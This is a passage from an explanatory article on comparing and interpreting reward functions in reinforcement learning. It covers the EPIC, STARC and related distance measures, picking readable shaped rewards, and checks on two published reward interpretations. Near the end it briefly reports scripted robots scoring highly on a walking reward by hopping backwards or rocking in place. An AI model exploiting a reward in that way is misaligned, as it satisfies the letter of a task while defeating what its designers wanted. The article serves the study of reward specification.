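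C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Shaping R with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. The average reward for leaving s′ cancels γΦ(s′), the average reward for leaving s cancels −Φ(s), and the last term removes the remaining constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the standardized versions of the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards.

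Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that optimizes one reward instead of another loses at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the size of the reward used to judge the agent. K is large if the best policies often make transitions that are rare in the chosen set, so the guarantee is weak when that set has poor coverage.

EPIC also averages over impossible transitions, such as eating the apple and landing in the right room, and a learned reward may be arbitrary on those transitions. Wulfe and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with a variant called DARD, which uses a model of the environment to pick more realistic transitions.

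Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignore how a reward depends on the next state, as long as its expected value stays the same. One member replaces the reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where V is the value of a state under some fixed policy. This is the advantage of each action under that policy. The method scales the advantages to length 1 and measures the distance between the two results. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also limits the worst-case loss from both above and below, whereas EPIC gives no lower limit.

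With a random policy and ordinary Euclidean distance, the scale runs from 0 to 2. Here is how some other rewards compare with those of the original agent:

| Reward | Apple, loaf, platter | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy from the previous section | 0, −1, 0 | 0 |
| Ridge fit on (apples, loaves) | 1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0 |
| Ridge fit on (loaves, items) | 1, 1, 1.2 | 1.22 |
| Tastes reversed | 1, 2, 1.8 | 1.93 |

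The first ridge fit halves every reward, which does not change the distance. A distance of zero can therefore support the claim that the agent prefers an apple to a loaf, but not the claim that it prefers the apple by 1.

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.86 for their method and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Estimates were less reliable in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states. The distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the opposite reward. The estimates still ranked the four test rewards correctly, but a researcher who saw only the 0.90 would probably conclude that two equivalent rewards were different.

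Missing data cause similar trouble for EPIC. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) shaped one reward in 1,000 random ways and calculated the standard version of the reward for the same transition each time. The result should not have changed, but its standard deviation rose from 0 with all transitions available to 2.84 with a third missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their alternative, SRRD, averages over the transitions in the data and was more stable. They also object that STARC distances need value functions, which can take about as much computation as training a policy.

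A robot's high score is weak evidence that the reward it was trained on is nearly right. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a robot on it and revises it. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the resulting rewards had EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But distance barely correlated with score, with rank correlations of −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on a second set. This doesn't contradict the EPIC guarantee, because the guarantee is about optimal policies and these robots had limited training.

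### Choosing the most readable reward

Measuring a distance requires two rewards. With only one, a researcher can look for the equivalent reward that is easiest to understand. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search over potentials for the shaped reward that minimizes a chosen objective. Objectives include the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are mostly zero, and the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards.

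In a 10 × 10 grid, Jenner and Gleave applied several kinds of shaping, including random shaping, to a simple goal reward, and their method recovered something close to the original each time. It worked less well on learned rewards: one learned from comparisons between trajectories was still noisy afterwards, and one learned from demonstrations was further from the true reward. They argue that the remaining noise probably comes from real errors in the learned rewards. That is plausible, since in a second environment the method recovered clean rewards from simple shaped copies of the true reward.

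The most readable reward isn't necessarily the true one, however. In the apples-and-loaves example, the lowest average absolute reward comes from setting Φ to 1.8 in both rooms and 1.62 at the start:

| | Go left | Go right | Apple | Loaf | Platter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Most readable reward | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |

The average falls from 0.96 to 0.2, but the agent now seems to dislike loaves and be indifferent to the platter. The apple still scores 1 higher than the loaf. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing users several versions, which would help them notice that this difference stays fixed even when the signs change.

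### Two published interpretations

In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) interpret learned weights in Taxi, a small grid world where a taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger. Their method fits the agent's state values with a weighted sum of 19 named features and uses the result as a potential for reward shaping. The feature for "passenger in the taxi" had the highest weight, and they conclude that the model identifies having the passenger as a key subgoal.

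In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study a reward model, a network that learns from human choices to score a language model's responses. They split its internal representation into 128 numbers, whose weighted sum is the reward, and 512 that are supposed to contain nothing relevant to the reward. They claim that the reward follows what people care about, such as correct answers, and not irrelevant properties such as length.

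| Check | Taxi weights | Factored reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Restate as outcomes | passes in part | passes |
| Refit | passes in part | passes in part |
| Hold out data | not attempted | better than rivals, but with clear errors |
| Change the rewards | tried, but uninformative | not attempted |
| Edit the weights | not attempted | not attempted (edits to responses instead) |

The 19 Taxi features are probably indicators for five rows, five columns, five passenger locations and four destinations. If so, exactly one row feature and one passenger feature equal 1 at any time. Adding 10 to every row weight and subtracting 10 from every passenger weight would then change no predicted value, but "passenger in the taxi" would no longer rank highest. It would still have a higher weight than a passenger waiting elsewhere, which is enough to support a modest claim about progress.

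Kim and colleagues averaged the weights over ten seeds but don't report how much the weights varied between seeds. They also tried a sparser reward, which "didn't work well at all", but that was a failure of training and doesn't test the interpretation. When they gave the finished shaping function to new agents, all five learned the task, while four of five did without it. This small difference concerns the whole function rather than any single weight.

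A deeper problem with treating these weights as values is that they predict future reward, so a high weight can just mean that delivery is near. They also enter the reward only through potential shaping, which EPIC and STARC remove. Editing them might change how fast an agent learns, but it shouldn't change the best policy.

**The factored reward model.** Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method identifies the relevant factors up to an invertible transformation. That transformation need not be linear, so the result doesn't justify interpreting a single factor or weight. But their main claim is about the rewards for different responses, which don't depend on the choice of basis.

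Three training runs gave similar accuracy, though the paper doesn't compare their spans. On mathematics benchmarks that differed from the training data, the model scored the correct response higher in 85.6% of pairs, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. Since the correct answers were known, disagreement between human raters can't explain the remaining errors.

The best evidence comes from editing only the final answers of mathematical solutions. Replacing a right answer with a wrong one lowered the reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. Replacing a wrong answer with the right one raised the reward in 86.6% of cases. A penalty for mismatches between the answer and the reasoning would not explain this increase, because correcting the answer also creates a mismatch.

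The evidence about length is weaker because it compares different responses instead of lengthening the same one. Yang and colleagues' test with a stock opening phrase is more convincing. They added the phrase mostly to preferred responses during training, then at random during testing. Their model's average accuracy on the original dialogue benchmark was 1.7 points lower than after normal training, while the standard model's was 11.4 points lower. These experiments support a claim about what changes the reward, but finding out what individual factors do would require editing them.

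### Does a given task count as a value?

Interpreting weights is most justified when a designer fixes the features in advance and supplies the weight vector w as an input that controls the agent's behaviour. Agents with universal successor features can work this way. For example, the agent takes the apple when the designer enters (2, 1) and the loaf when the designer enters (1, 2). The features have known meanings, the requested reward is in their span, and anyone can test a prediction by entering another vector. If training succeeded, w describes the agent's current task.

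Whether the task is also one of the agent's values depends on what we want the word "values" to explain. If values are whatever best predicts an agent's choices, the task qualifies for as long as it lasts. But we usually expect values to persist when instructions change. For example, a courier's tastes don't change when the job switches from fetching apples to fetching loaves. Skalse and Abate make the related point that a reward inferred from behaviour needn't match a person's real intentions if the aim is to imitate the person, but it must if the aim is to understand their motives. Similarly, w is enough to predict what the agent will do on this task, but not on every task.

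The supplied weights may not match the designer's values either. In the robot study, a benchmark's reward for walking gave high scores to scripted robots that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place. The reward matched the task as written, but presumably not what its designers wanted.

To look for values that belong to the agent, a researcher can vary the task and see what stays the same. Suppose the agent starts in the left room, where the platter isn't available and it must choose between an apple and a loaf. The weight on apples is fixed at 2 while the weight on loaves rises from 1. An agent that follows only its task should switch to the loaf when the loaf's weight passes 2. If it waits until 2.5, it is acting as if an apple were worth 0.5 more relative to a loaf than the task specifies. If the same bias appears under many other task vectors, it is a better candidate than w for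 the agent's own value. The bias might also be a flaw left over from training, and a researcher can't tell which it is from the switching point alone.
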